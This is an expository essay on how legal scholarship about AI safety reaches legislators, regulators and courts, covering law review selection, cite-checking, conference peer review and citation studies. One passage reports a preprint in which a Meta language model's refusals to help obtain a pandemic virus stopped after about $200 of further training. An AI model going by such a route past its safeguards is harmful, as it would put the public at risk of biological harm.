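# How legal scholarship on AI safety reaches regulators and courts

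## Law journals, technical venues and the routes into law

Legal scholarship on AI safety is writing, mostly by law professors, about how law could keep artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Such harm includes cyberattacks and engineered pandemics that AI systems make easier, and accidents in which a system pursues aims its developers never intended. The field took shape in 2023 and 2024. Legal scholars publish mainly in law reviews, while the researchers who build and test AI systems publish at machine-learning conferences and on arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before or without formal review. Both groups propose ways to govern dangerous AI. Some of these proposals, or similar ones, later appear in statutes, official reports or judgments, and it is often hard to tell whether they came from the papers.

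### What law reviews publish

Law reviews are journals of legal scholarship, and in the United States law students usually run them, choosing and editing the articles. Five articles give a fair idea of what law reviews have published on AI safety. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) argued that regulators should prepare for rare and extreme harms from AI, much as they do for pandemics and financial crises. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) wanted governments to regulate AI as a technology, starting at the research stage, and not only its separate uses. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposed using tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, to impose punitive damages that would charge developers for the risk of disasters too large to compensate. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected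 Speech*, Salib argued that a chatbot's output is nobody's protected speech under the US Constitution. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) proposed that the law place duties on AI agents themselves (systems that do computer work as competently as a human expert) and require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders.

Most such articles follow one plan. The author describes a problem, sets out the existing doctrine (the rules that courts have developed and the tests by which they apply them), argues that the doctrine or current legislation handles the problem badly, and proposes a reform. Kolt's article follows this plan closely. It describes the risks of current systems, the market pressures that leave companies little reason to reduce them, and American and European proposals and their gaps, then ends with five principles for regulators. One is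 that cost-benefit analysis should give more weight to worst-case outcomes.

The closing proposal of a law review article is the part a legislator could use, and it can be short. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe and colleagues, is 73 pages long, and its Part on implementation and enforcement takes up about seven. Arbel, Tokson and Lin gave domestic regulation about five pages out of more than seventy. Much of the rest is definitions, replies to objections, and the many footnotes that result from law reviews expecting a source for almost every statement. *Law-Following AI* reaches footnote 38 by its eighth page.

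In a machine-learning paper, researchers report something they built or measured, explain the method, and compare the results with earlier ones, usually in far fewer pages than a law article. Other researchers in the field review papers submitted to conferences, but a preprint can be posted on arXiv without their approval. arXiv also holds some papers that are entirely policy proposals. Technical and legal writers can use the same result for different purposes. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology posted a preprint describing how a language model from Meta refused to help someone obtain a pandemic virus, and how the refusals stopped after about $200 of further training. The researchers presented this as their finding, while Arbel, Tokson and Lin opened their article with it as the first step in an argument that existing legal doctrine is ill-equipped for highly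 capable AI. They label the preprint an "unpublished manuscript" in a footnote, and O'Keefe and colleagues label arXiv papers the same way. The label is accurate, but it doesn't show a judge or a legislator's assistant whether other scientists accept the result.

Legal and technical readers share little vocabulary. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of AXRP, a podcast for AI safety researchers, the host guessed that the term "tort law" would confuse most listeners and asked what it meant. Weil also wrote a summary for a technical forum, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, which condensed an 80-page article that had taken about six months to research and write.

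### The people behind the literature

Arbel, Tokson and Lin complained in 2024 that computer scientists and technologists dominated the debate on regulating AI and that lawyers had said little, with two notable exceptions, including Kolt. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a preprint by scholars from several universities and institutes, says that research on alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the limits that its developers or users intend) has in turn generally overlooked law.

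A deliberate effort to close the gap began in August 2023, when more than twenty legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Arbel, Copus and colleagues (2024) published the resulting research agenda, *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*, which ranges from constitutional law to tax, on Lawfare, a website on law and national security. They also announced a new Center for Law & AI Risk, where scholars could try out draft papers.

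The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is a think tank that began at Harvard Law School in 2019 as the Legal Priorities Project. It looked at pandemics and institutional design before settling on AI alone, according to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*. It had 28 staff at the end of 2025. At the University of Alabama, Yonathan Arbel leads a programme with a focus on AI safety. The law school's *AI Legal Studies* lists *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* as part of an "AI Safety Legal Paper Series".

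The legal scholars working on AI safety are a small group, and they hold several posts at once. Salib is a visiting fellow at LawAI, an adviser to the Center for AI Safety, a contributing editor at Lawfare and co-director of the Center for Law & AI Risk, according to LawAI's *Prof Peter N. Salib*. A Harvard College notice for a talk in February 2026 lists Weil as another LawAI fellow and a regular consultant to legislators. This overlap makes it easier to find who might have taken an idea to an official, but harder to tell which article the idea came from, because these scholars read one another's drafts.

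### Seven routes to an official

An idea in a law review can reach a legislator, regulator or judge in at least seven ways, some of which leave much more evidence than others.

| Route | What happens | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A judge or agency names the article in a judgment, rule or report | The reference itself |
| Amicus brief | Someone who is not a party to a case gives the court a written argument that uses the article | The brief, in the court's file |
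| Testimony | The author speaks before a legislative committee | A hearing record |
| Help with drafting | The author writes or corrects text for a legislator or agency | Often only the author's own account |
| Restatement | The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, takes up the idea in a summary of judge-made law | Drafts and notes; courts then cite the Restatement, and perhaps not the article |
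| Think-tank paper | A policy organisation rewrites the idea for officials | The paper, and any citation of it |
| A law clerk's reading | A judge's legal assistant, often a recent graduate, reads the article and uses it in research or a draft | None, unless the judge cites it |

Scholars of AI safety have already used several routes into law. According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the institute drafted model legislation and regulation that year, reviewed proposed policies and briefed legislative staff. Its director, Christoph Winter, advised the European Union's AI Office on the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Winter, a co-author of *Law-Following AI*, also testified before the European Parliament and recommended that it require AI systems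 to follow the law. All this comes from the institute's own account of its work, written for supporters, which is good evidence that the advice and testimony took place but does little to show what effect they had.

Think-tank papers can resemble law review articles, footnotes included, but their authors choose subjects with officials in mind. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) is a primer for lawmakers. It sorts AI harms into six kinds, covers seven points in the industry where lawmakers could intervene, from chip makers to end users, and takes no side on any particular policy.

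Legal scholarship on AI safety can also reach judges. *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (2024), a law journal essay, argues that courts deciding lawsuits over AI are already regulating it, because their rulings settle who can sue and what counts as an injury. The American Law Institute could have considerable influence on such rulings. In October 2024 it approved a project on civil liability for AI, confined for now to bodily injury and property damage. Two professors are in charge of the drafting: Mark Geistfeld and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a co-author of *Law-Following AI*. Geistfeld explained in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that the project will produce "Principles" rather than a Restatement because there are not yet enough decided cases to restate. The participants listed in the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* include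 judges from three federal courts of appeals and lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Judges are therefore reading scholars' drafts of a text they may one day apply. The work is unfinished, and the institute scheduled a meeting on a draft for 26 June 2026.

### Why statutes hide their sources

Judges can cite articles, and so can agencies when they explain a rule, but a statute consists of definitions, duties, powers and penalties, with no place to credit whoever thought of them. European laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for what follows. The AI Act has 180 of them, but recitals explain a provision's purpose and rarely credit its author. The drafting process makes ideas even harder to trace. Professional drafters put proposals into their legislature's house style, so a scholar's phrasing may disappear even where the idea survives, and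 they borrow freely from existing statutes.

Anyone tracing the origins of a provision has to work from related documents, such as committee reports, hearing transcripts, earlier versions of the bill, comments from outside groups and statements by sponsors. These documents are incomplete evidence, since a phone call between a professor and a senator's aide may leave no written record.

### Three tests of influence

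There is a reasonable case that an article influenced a law or a judgment when the article came first, the official text shares content distinctive to it, and a documented person or paper carried the idea from one to the other. Influence is a stronger claim than uptake, which is the use of a proposal in an official text, with or without credit.

Whether a legal article came before a bill can depend on which of the article's several dates is used. O'Keefe set out an early version of the idea behind *Law-Following AI* in 2022, in *Law-Following AI 1* and later posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. The article's citation on The ALI Adviser dates the manuscript to 2 May 2025. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) published a short version for policy readers, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, on 14 May, and the *Fordham Law Review* printed the full article later that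 year. A bill from June 2025 would come before the printed article but after all the earlier versions. It is fair to count from the first public version, provided the bill's drafters could plausibly have seen it.

When a law review proposal precedes a similar bill, the timing alone proves very little about whether the proposal influenced the bill. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025, by Curl and Rozenshtein's count, and enacted almost 150. With that many bills, almost any sensible proposal in a law review will resemble some later bill.

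Distinctive content separates a borrowing from a resemblance. A statute requiring AI agents to obey the law would not point to *Law-Following AI* as its source, since, as O'Keefe and colleagues note, the idea goes back to Isaac Asimov's science fiction, and researchers were already calling it commonplace in 2019. A statute that placed legal duties on AI agents without making them legal persons would be stronger evidence of borrowing, because Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critique posted on arXiv, identifies that combination as the proposal's central innovation. Shared errors, odd numbers and unusual definitions are also useful evidence, because two drafters are unlikely to arrive at them separately.

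Legal scholarship can reach regulators and courts through a witness, a brief, a memo or a co-author who later joins a drafting committee. Law review articles offer some evidence of these routes, because authors use the first footnote to thank people who commented on drafts. Kolt thanked discussants at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a technical research group. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thanked Diane Wood, the American Law Institute's director. An acknowledgment means the person probably knew the work, but it doesn't show that they used it.

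The second test has yet to be run on a case in California. In April 2025, LawAI sent comments on a state working group's draft report on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. LawAI recommended substantive changes to the definitions and to the passages on whistleblowers and liability, and in June it said it was satisfied with the final version. The comments came before the final report and were a documented route for LawAI's advice to reach the working group. To show influence, one would have to compare the draft, the comments and the final report and find changes that match LawAI's advice and nobody else's.

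An invented example shows how a proposal can pass the first test and fail the others. In March 2024 a law professor publishes an article proposing that developers of frontier models report any serious accident to the state within 72 hours and deposit a sealed copy of the model with an independent laboratory, so that investigators can rerun the events. Two years later a state enacts a law with a 72-hour reporting duty, and the professor's university announces that the legislature has adopted the proposal. The article did come first, but 72 hours was already the deadline for reporting data breaches to regulators under European privacy law, and the statute does not require a sealed copy, the only element unique to the professor's proposal. Neither the article nor its author appears in the committee's papers, and the sponsor said at a hearing that the deadline came from Europe. An assistant may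 have read the article, but there is no reason to believe it made a difference.

If the statute included the sealed copy, the case that the drafter took the idea from the professor would be much stronger, even if the committee's papers didn't mention the professor. But both might have taken it from the same engineer's conference talk. A memo from the professor in the committee's files, dated before the clause first appeared in the bill, would largely settle the question.

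## How law journals choose and check articles

A law review's student editors decide whether to publish an article and then check its footnotes against the sources. Most law reviews do not require an expert to approve what the article proposes, although an official who comes across it later may assume that experts did.

### From submission to offer

Law professors submit a paper to many journals at once, through online services such as Scholastica, whereas scholars in most other fields submit to one at a time. Most law submissions come in two short seasons. Friedman (2018) reports in *Fixing Law Reviews* that at least 80 percent of the articles submitted through Scholastica arrive in the six weeks after 1 February or the six weeks after 1 August. One journal logged 235 submissions in one week of March 2006 and six in one week of July. The spring rush comes just as new editors take over, so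 students with three semesters of legal education choose many of the articles. The Utah Law Review's board chose its outside articles for the whole next academic year in February, according to the University of Utah's *Student editors share behind-the-scenes action of the Utah Law Review*.

Authors usually use an offer from one journal to seek a better one. Suppose the journal ranked 80th offers to publish an article and gives the author a week to answer. The author then sends an expedite request to the higher-ranked journals that haven't yet refused, telling them about the offer and asking them to decide within the week. If the journal ranked 40th makes an offer, the author can repeat the process. Authors do this because law schools weigh a journal's rank when they award tenure, and because articles in higher-ranked journals attract more citations. Editors who receive an expedite request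 may have a few days to decide, and sometimes less than a day.

*The Law Review Article Selection Process* (Nance and Steinberg, 2008) has the best figures on how editors reach a decision. Nance and Steinberg, who had recently been student editors, emailed about 400 student-edited journals to ask how they chose articles in the 2005–06 academic year, and received 191 responses from 163 journals. On average, between three and four editors read an article before the journal made an offer, and about three had to agree. A quarter of the respondents could make an offer without consulting anyone. Almost half never asked a professor to read an article first, and only 9 percent always did.

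Friedman, a law professor at New York University, later surveyed 142 editors at 98 schools' main law reviews. About 20 percent never sought faculty advice and 8 percent always did. Friedman left out the specialist journals that made up about half of Nance and Steinberg's sample, so the two surveys don't show whether consultation became more common.

In *Navigating the law review article selection process*, Christensen and Oseid (2007) collected answers from 61 journals, and most respondents said they spent between five and thirty minutes on an article before deciding. Several editors at top-50 law schools said they received 1,500 to 2,000 articles a year. Friedman calculates that if five editors screen 2,000 submissions, each has 400 to read. *Law-Following AI*, an article on the legal duties of AI agents, is 73 pages long. Nobody can read that closely in half an hour, so an editor who keeps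 to that pace must judge it largely by its introduction, footnotes and authors.

### What editors look for

Nance and Steinberg gave editors a list of 57 facts about an article or its author and asked how much each would influence a decision to publish, from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour). These are some of the averages:

| Fact known to the editor | Average influence |
|---|---|
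| The author is highly influential in the field | +2.53 |
| The article fills a gap in the literature | +2.22 |
| The topic would interest the general legal public | +2.17 |
| The author works at a highly ranked law school | +1.82 |
| The topic has been in the news in the past year | +1.73 |
| Many people are currently writing about the topic | −0.34 |
| The author works at a poorly ranked law school | −0.50 |
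| The journal published a major article on a similar topic last year | −1.20 |
| The author has no law degree | −1.52 |
| Many footnotes give no page number | −1.57 |

The author's reputation scored highest, as critics of law reviews had long said it would. They usually argued that students can't judge scholarship and rely on the author's name instead. Nance and Steinberg doubted this, because if editors used reputation to measure quality, a weak reputation should count heavily against an author. It hardly did, since 69 percent of editors called a job at a highly ranked school a positive or strongly positive factor, but only 6 percent called a job at a poorly ranked one a negative or strongly negative factor. Nance and Steinberg suggested that editors want well-known authors because other scholars will cite them, and citations raise the journal's rank.

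That explanation fits the numbers, but it doesn't help unknown authors much, because a journal that prints a dozen articles a year and gives most of the places to famous authors has few left for anyone else. The editors may also have understated their interest in fame. When Nance and Steinberg asked them to rank seven general criteria, they put the author's notability last, perhaps because they knew that was the respectable answer.

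In that ranking, editors put an article's potential to influence other scholarship first and its potential to change the law sixth (fourth at the 25 highest-ranked journals). An article that interests other professors therefore has an advantage with editors that one proposing a practical bill on AI incidents does not.

Nance and Steinberg also found that student editors chased fashionable topics less than their critics expected. Almost three-quarters of editors said that a crowded topic had little or no influence on them, while 18 percent counted it against an article and 9 percent counted it in the article's favour. But editors did like topics that had been in the news. A subject therefore does best when newspapers cover it and few law professors have written about it. AI safety fit that description fairly well in 2023 but fits it less well now. Boards may also limit how many articles they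 accept in a popular field. When Nance and Steinberg were editors at the University of Pennsylvania, their committee decided to take no more than two articles in any one area of law.

Christensen and Oseid found that editors considered where authors taught, where they had studied and what they had already published. Some also paid attention to the title. Just over half of the respondents at the top 25 schools said the author's first footnote, which contains the acknowledgments, influenced them. This gives authors a reason to thank as many prominent people as they can, even for brief comments, so an acknowledgment is weaker evidence that the person knew the work well.

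All these surveys rely on what editors say about themselves, and other evidence conflicts on how much an author's employer affects the outcome. Friedman cites experiments in which authors sent out the same article on different letterheads and received better offers with the more prestigious one. But *Letterhead Bias and Blind Review*, which compared journals that hide authors' identities from editors with journals that don't, concluded that the author's school was not a significant factor. Individual journals also differ. The Florida State University Law Review's *Manuscript Review Criteria* states that its editors "strongly" play down credentials and publication history in favour of argument and research. It is safe to conclude that most editors notice who wrote an article, but much less certain how many articles they accept or refuse for that reason.

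The low score for authors without a law degree may matter more for AI safety than the preference for famous professors, because much of the expertise on dangerous AI belongs to engineers and computer scientists. Only three items on the list scored lower: a student author, numerous typing and grammatical errors, and footnotes without page numbers. The score comes from a survey taken about twenty years ago, and editors today may be more welcoming to computer scientists writing about AI. But an engineer with a legal proposal would still be wise to find a co-author who teaches law.

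### Editors' politics

Editors' political views also affect which articles they accept. In *Political Ideology and the Law Review Selection Process*, Chilton, Masur and Rozema (2020) estimated the politics of student editors and the authors they accepted at 15 top law reviews from 1990 to 2005. Boards with a higher share of conservatives accepted a higher share of articles by conservatives. An earlier draft used political donation records, and more than half of the editors and authors had donated at some point between 1979 and 2016. The ABA Journal's *Does ideology influence editors' law review picks?* reported that, by this measure, 22 percent of editors and 15 percent of authors were conservative.

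The draft, *Political Discrimination in the Law Review Selection Process*, also estimated that a journal would accept about 29 percent more articles by conservatives under its most conservative board than under its most liberal one. That figure should be treated as rough because news reports of the draft described a 20-year period, which is not the period in the published article, and the University of Chicago's repository now marks the draft as withdrawn.

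The professors tested whether editors simply prefer authors who agree with them or are better at judging arguments from a political position they share. If editors simply preferred such authors, they would accept weaker articles from their own side, and those articles would later attract fewer citations. The articles by like-minded authors attracted more, so the professors concluded that the second explanation was right.

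The finding about conservatives and liberals doesn't apply directly to AI risk, because donations are weak evidence of what a student thinks about it, but the explanation for the finding may still apply. If editors are best at judging arguments they already know well, a board whose members have studied some computer science should be better at telling a strong article on AI from a weak one. Few boards can count on having such members every year.

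### Months of checking

Once the author accepts an offer, the editors begin work on the text. In Friedman's survey, 95 percent of journals had a cite-checking stage, in which students collect the sources and confirm that each one exists and supports the sentence that cites it. More than half also had a separate round to format the citations according to the *Bluebook*, a citation manual of almost 600 pages. At about half the journals, more than five editors worked on the substance of each article, and the most common practice was to send it back to the author three times. In Nance and Steinberg's experience, articles often appeared in print well over a year after the author accepted the offer.

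Even people who think little of student editors value cite-checking. Richard Posner, a federal judge and one of the harshest critics of law reviews, called it "a useful service" that faculty-edited journals seldom provide. Steven Lubet, a law professor quoted in Green's *The Law Review Project*, argued that because students are aware of how little they know, they ask for proof of statements that expert reviewers let pass.

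Articles on AI safety often cite technical research that cite-checkers can't fully assess. A cite-checker can open the preprint on the Meta model that Arbel, Tokson and Lin cite and confirm that they describe it accurately, but few law students have the training to judge whether the experiment was sound or whether its results apply to other models. One editor told Friedman that the journal would "not publish many more data-heavy articles" because the team had neither the time nor, usually, the skill to verify the data. If other boards feel the same way, they will favour articles that cite technical findings in footnotes over articles that present and test them.

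Authors also rewrite articles after acceptance, sometimes fundamentally. Peer-reviewed journals don't allow this, because their reviewers approved a particular text. The freedom to rewrite is useful in a field where systems change every few months, because an author can replace an outdated example or respond to a new statute. But if an author changes the argument, the editors who chose the article never decided whether the new one was good enough to publish.

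### Friedman's case and Green's defence

Friedman argues that student editors are in an impossible position because, though bright, they don't know the literature, can't tell whether an idea is new, and leave the job as soon as they have learned it. Expedite requests further reduce their time, because editors must drop the article they are reading to deal with one that another journal is about to take. The problem has grown as legal scholarship has borrowed more from economics, statistics and other disciplines. Friedman cites a survey by Richard Wise and colleagues of about two thousand professors, students, lawyers and judges, in which every group agreed that student editors' limited legal knowledge harmed the choice of articles. But most of the lawyers, professors and judges who answered a 1992 survey supported selection by students, mainly because of what the students learned from it.

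Friedman also offers what he calls a "perverse defense" of the system. The United States has more than 500 student-edited journals, so almost any competent article gets published. Lower-ranked journals make the first offers, higher-ranked journals learn of those offers, and good articles move up. Real expert review happens after publication, when other scholars cite the article or ignore it. On this view, it hardly matters that a second-year student can't recognise the best article on AI liability, because other scholars eventually will.

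The weak point in this defence is its assumption that each offer adds new information. If the first journal made its offer because the author was well known, and the next responds to both the offer and the name, an article can move up to a much higher-ranked journal without anyone testing its argument. Nance and Steinberg's figures suggest that the highest-ranked journals do respond to offers. An existing offer from a highly ranked review scored +1.54 with editors at the top 25 journals, but only +0.15 with editors at the lowest-ranked journals.

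Friedman rejects the defence for another reason, which is the burden on students at lower-ranked journals. They read hundreds of articles, choose some and then lose many of them to higher-ranked journals. The most common complaint in his survey was that authors trade up in this way, which 76 of the 118 editors who answered the question mentioned. He proposes that journals hide authors' names, stop considering articles by their own school's professors, add some peer review, and either limit the number of submissions or require authors to accept the first offer. Of these changes, requiring authors to accept the first offer would probably help technical articles the most, because editors who no longer had to race could send an article on AI to someone who understands it.

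Green, a law professor at Temple University, concedes that students are "not well suited" to selecting articles. He adds that an author's confident claims of originality can mislead them, since someone who has read little in a field has to guess what is new. He still defends student selection by pointing to the faults of expert review. Expert reviewers' careers and reputations depend on their field and on what counts as part of it, and they can favour their friends and shut out rival methods. Student boards change every year and have no commitment to any school of thought, which gives unfamiliar ideas a chance.

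Chilton made a similar point about politics to the ABA Journal. Students often don't know a professor's views and have to judge the article by its argument, but a professor reviewing a colleague's work usually knows the colleague's views and may have a stake in the dispute.

Green's argument is somewhat persuasive when applied to AI safety. If law reviews had relied on the field's small group of legal experts to approve articles in 2023, that group could have blocked articles by its critics. Authors also have to persuade students who are educated but not expert, which Green compares to a lawyer's task before a judge or jury. If a law student can follow an article, a senator's assistant probably can too. This doesn't make the article's technical claims more likely to be true, and Green doesn't argue that it does.

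### Review at machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning researchers face a different process. At NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field, authors may not have the same paper under review elsewhere, and reviewers and authors don't learn each other's names. The reviewers are machine-learning researchers, many of them doctoral students, who assess whether the work is sound, clear, significant and original. Authors reply to the criticisms, and then a more senior researcher recommends a decision. Authors also fill in a checklist on whether their claims match their results, what limitations the work has, and whether others could reproduce the experiments, but reviewers don't have to rerun any of them.

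Chance plays a large part in which papers are accepted. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS gave 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about 43 of them, or 26 percent. Because NeurIPS rejects most submissions, even committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on only about 35 percent. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected more than half. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23 percent. The organisers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had run its review again.

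Law reviews have not run a comparable experiment, so nobody knows whether their choices are more or less random than those at NeurIPS. The NeurIPS results weaken the idea that expert review would help law journals rank articles reliably. Years later, the organisers of the 2014 experiment concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognising poor papers but bad at picking out the best ones. Recognising poor papers is the more useful skill for a legislator relying on a technical claim.

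### One proposal under both systems

The law professor's hypothetical proposal from the previous section, that developers deposit a sealed copy of each frontier model with an independent laboratory, illustrates how the same idea might fare under the two kinds of review. The comparison below is inferred from how each system works, and real editors and reviewers might behave differently.

Law review editors would probably like the article because it fills a gap, its subject is in the news, and its author teaches law. The author would have to set out the existing law on trade secrets and on the government's power to take private property, and the cite-checkers would make sure the article describes the cases accurately. But the editors might well miss the basic technical problem that a sealed copy of the model may not be enough to rerun an accident, because an AI agent's behaviour also depends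 on its instructions, the tools and websites it used, and randomness in how it generates text.

A machine-learning reviewer would probably raise that difficulty at once and ask for an experiment that stages some accidents, replays them from a stored copy, and measures how often the same thing happens. Without such results, a conference would probably reject the paper from its main programme. The proposal would have a better chance in a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, opened such a track in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. But the reviewers there might not ask whether a state can force a company to hand over its most valuable property, or who would pay if the laboratory let the model leak. A legislature would need answers to both questions before it could act.

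Length would also separate the two versions. The Florida State review says that articles under 40 double-spaced pages have had an extremely low chance of an offer, although it will consider them as essays. In 2021, Harvard's law review strongly preferred articles under 25,000 words and Stanford's set a limit of 30,000, according to the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Submission of Student Articles for Publication* (2021). A conference paper is much shorter and has room for the experiment but little for the law. The professor and an engineer could write both papers and cite each in the other, but an official might then read only one.

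Officials can read legal scholarship before a journal has selected or checked it, because most law professors post drafts on SSRN, an online archive for the social sciences and law, before submitting them. Computer scientists used arXiv in much the same way for policy arguments until 31 October 2025, when arXiv began requiring computer science position papers and review articles, which survey existing research, to pass peer review at a journal or conference before it would post them. arXiv said that generative AI had made such papers quick to write and that its moderators could not keep up. An engineer with a proposal for regulating frontier models must now have it peer reviewed first or publish it elsewhere, while a law professor with the same proposal can still post it on SSRN without review and submit it to dozens of law reviews at once.

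## What a citation of legal scholarship shows

The usual way to measure a published article's influence is to count the later works that cite it. Some law schools also use these counts to assess their professors. A citation shows that a later author mentioned the article, but finding out whether that author used its argument requires reading the citing passage.

### Ten years of citations

Harrison and Mashburn (2015), in *Citations, Justifications, and the Troubled State of Legal Scholarship*, counted the citations to about 400 law journal pieces from 2003 and then read 200 of those citations closely. Both taught law at the University of Florida and thought law schools spent too much on research, which they estimated cost $240 million a year in professors' salaries alone. They deliberately chose a sample that would make legal scholarship look good, using only journals at the 100 highest-ranked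 law schools. The sample included 198 articles from the schools' main law reviews, 93 articles from specialist journals and 99 pieces by students. They followed the citations in Westlaw, a legal database, until the middle of 2014.

Over those ten years or so, courts cited the average article in a main law review 0.63 times. Secondary sources, which are mostly other law articles, cited it about 35 times. (The paper contains several small arithmetic errors, and its totals give 32.5 here.) Courts cited the average article in a specialist journal 0.2 times, and secondary sources cited it about 15 times.

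The citations were also unevenly spread. Courts never cited 125 of the 198 articles in main law reviews, although scholars cited nearly all of them. Even scholars may never cite an article in a less prestigious journal. Harrison and Mashburn quote a 2007 article by Thomas Smith, *The Web of Law*, which found that 43 percent of law articles are never cited and about 79 percent are cited ten times or fewer.

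Scholars cited articles in the 15 highest-ranked reviews about 75 times each and articles in the other reviews about 20 times. In a regression that held other factors constant, each step down the ranking was associated with about half a scholarly citation fewer. This doesn't prove that scholars cite an article because of where it appeared, since the top reviews have more submissions to choose from and may publish more useful articles.

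For courts, the evidence is less clear. Half the articles in the top 15 reviews had at least one court citation, compared with a quarter of the rest, but the regression showed no statistically significant link between a journal's rank and the number of court citations. With only 126 court citations, Harrison and Mashburn could easily have missed a real effect. They suggest that editors at lower-ranked reviews are almost as good as editors at the top reviews at choosing articles that courts find useful. If so, an author writing about liability for AI accidents has less reason to move an article to a more famous journal, at least if the intended reader is a judge.

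Harrison and Mashburn also concluded that scholars favour authors who graduated from elite law schools. But if the paper correctly describes how it coded the schools, its figures mean the opposite, so this finding is best set aside.

### What the citing authors used

Harrison and Mashburn then read 100 court citations and sorted them by what the court had taken from the article.

| What the court used | Citations out of 100 | Example |
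|---|---|---|
| The author's reasoning | 18 | A 2004 antitrust decision drew on a professor's account of why a seller may charge some customers more than others |
| Only description, such as facts or a summary of the law | 54 | A court cited an article for what a surveillance statute allows the authorities to obtain |
| Neither | 28 | A judge listed an article on the war on terrorism after opinion pieces from *Time* and *National Review Online* |

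The researchers tried to be generous, and admitted that the antitrust article might not belong in the top row because its point was fairly obvious economics. When they checked their results on 50 court citations of articles from 2001, they found that only five used the cited author's reasoning.

Scholars' citations were less often substantive, meaning that the author discussed the earlier work in the text and clearly answered it or built on it. Two out of 100 citations in later scholarship met that standard. In 49, the author cited the article to support a fact or an opinion. Harrison and Mashburn compared this use to hearsay, because it often showed only that someone else had made the same assertion. In the remaining 49, the article had no clear connection to anything the author was arguing. In the check on articles from 2001, one scholarly citation in 50 was substantive.

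Part of the explanation is that authors, and sometimes editors, add footnotes just to satisfy law reviews' demand for sources. The contrast between 18 and 2 may also be exaggerated, because a court only had to respond to an article's theme or reasoning to count, while a scholar had to engage with the article openly in the text. Harrison and Mashburn acknowledged that other readers might sort the scholarly citations differently.

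Judges also cite so few articles that scholars still use articles' reasoning more often. Over ten years, courts use the reasoning of the average article in a main law review about 0.11 times if 18 percent of their citations are of this kind, and scholars use it about 0.65 times if 2 percent of theirs are. The estimate for scholars is very rough because it depends on just two citations.

Suppose a court hearing a lawsuit over an AI accident cites an article by the invented law professor from the earlier sections, who wants developers to deposit sealed copies of their models. The judge might cite the article for the number of states that require accident reports, include it in a list of writings on AI accidents, or accept its argument that a developer who kept no copy of the model should have to prove what went wrong. Each would add one to a citation count, but only the last would show that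 the professor's reasoning had affected the law.

Descriptive citations still matter, and in AI cases they may be risky. A judge who cites a law review article to explain how a language model works relies on a law professor for a technical fact that the journal's cite-checkers probably couldn't assess. An error could pass from a preprint to an article and then into a judgment.

### The chance that a court visibly uses an article

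These figures give a rough estimate of how often courts use an article's reasoning. Courts cited 82 of the 291 articles from the main law reviews and specialist journals, or 28 percent (73 from the main reviews and 9 from the specialist journals). If each cited article was cited once, and 18 percent of court citations use the author's reasoning, then courts used the reasoning of about 5 percent of the articles (18 percent of 28 percent).

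Elsewhere in the paper, Harrison and Mashburn say that 64 of the 291 articles, or 22 percent, accounted for all the court citations. Using that smaller count makes little difference, since it lowers the answer from about 5 percent to about 4 percent. Their breakdown by rank fits the smaller count better. Half of the 30 articles in the top 15 reviews and a quarter of the other 168 come to 57, and the nine from specialist journals bring the total to 66.

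Other uncertainties affect the estimate of 5 percent more. Courts cited some articles several times, and each citation was another chance for a judge to use the article's reasoning. The paper's table shows 146 court citations to the 291 articles, and 18 percent of those is about 26. If each of the 26 were to a different article, courts would have visibly used 9 percent of the articles. But the check on articles from 2001 found a rate of 10 percent instead of 18, which would lower the estimate to 3 percent. Four or five percent is a reasonable middle figure for articles at well-ranked schools, and the figure for all law reviews is probably lower.

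The estimate covers only visible use. Harrison and Mashburn accept that judges don't cite everything that influences them, that a lawyer can take an argument from an article without naming it, and that a judge may have learned an idea from a teacher who read it in a law review. Their count also misses officials who use an article without citing it in writing. But Harrison and Mashburn doubt that many uncited articles have a large hidden readership. SSRN downloads also depend heavily on the rank of the journal that eventually publishes the article, so obscure articles don't seem to make up for their lack of citations by having many readers who don't cite them.

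One argument for taking citations more seriously is that judges are free to ignore legal scholarship, so a judge's choice to cite it has some bearing on the decision (Schwartz and Petherbridge, quoted in Curry and Miller, 2016, *Case Citation Patterns in the U.S. Courts of Appeals*). This is a fair point about the 54 descriptive citations, since a judge who needs a summary of the law could usually find one elsewhere.

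A citation is less convincing evidence of influence when the article appears only in a list. Curry and Miller studied why judges and law professors cite earlier court decisions, and their count of citations by judges left out decisions that were merely listed. They did count critical citations, because a judge who takes the trouble to reject an argument has been affected by it. The same rule would work well for scholarship, leaving out articles that are merely listed and counting serious criticism as well as agreement.

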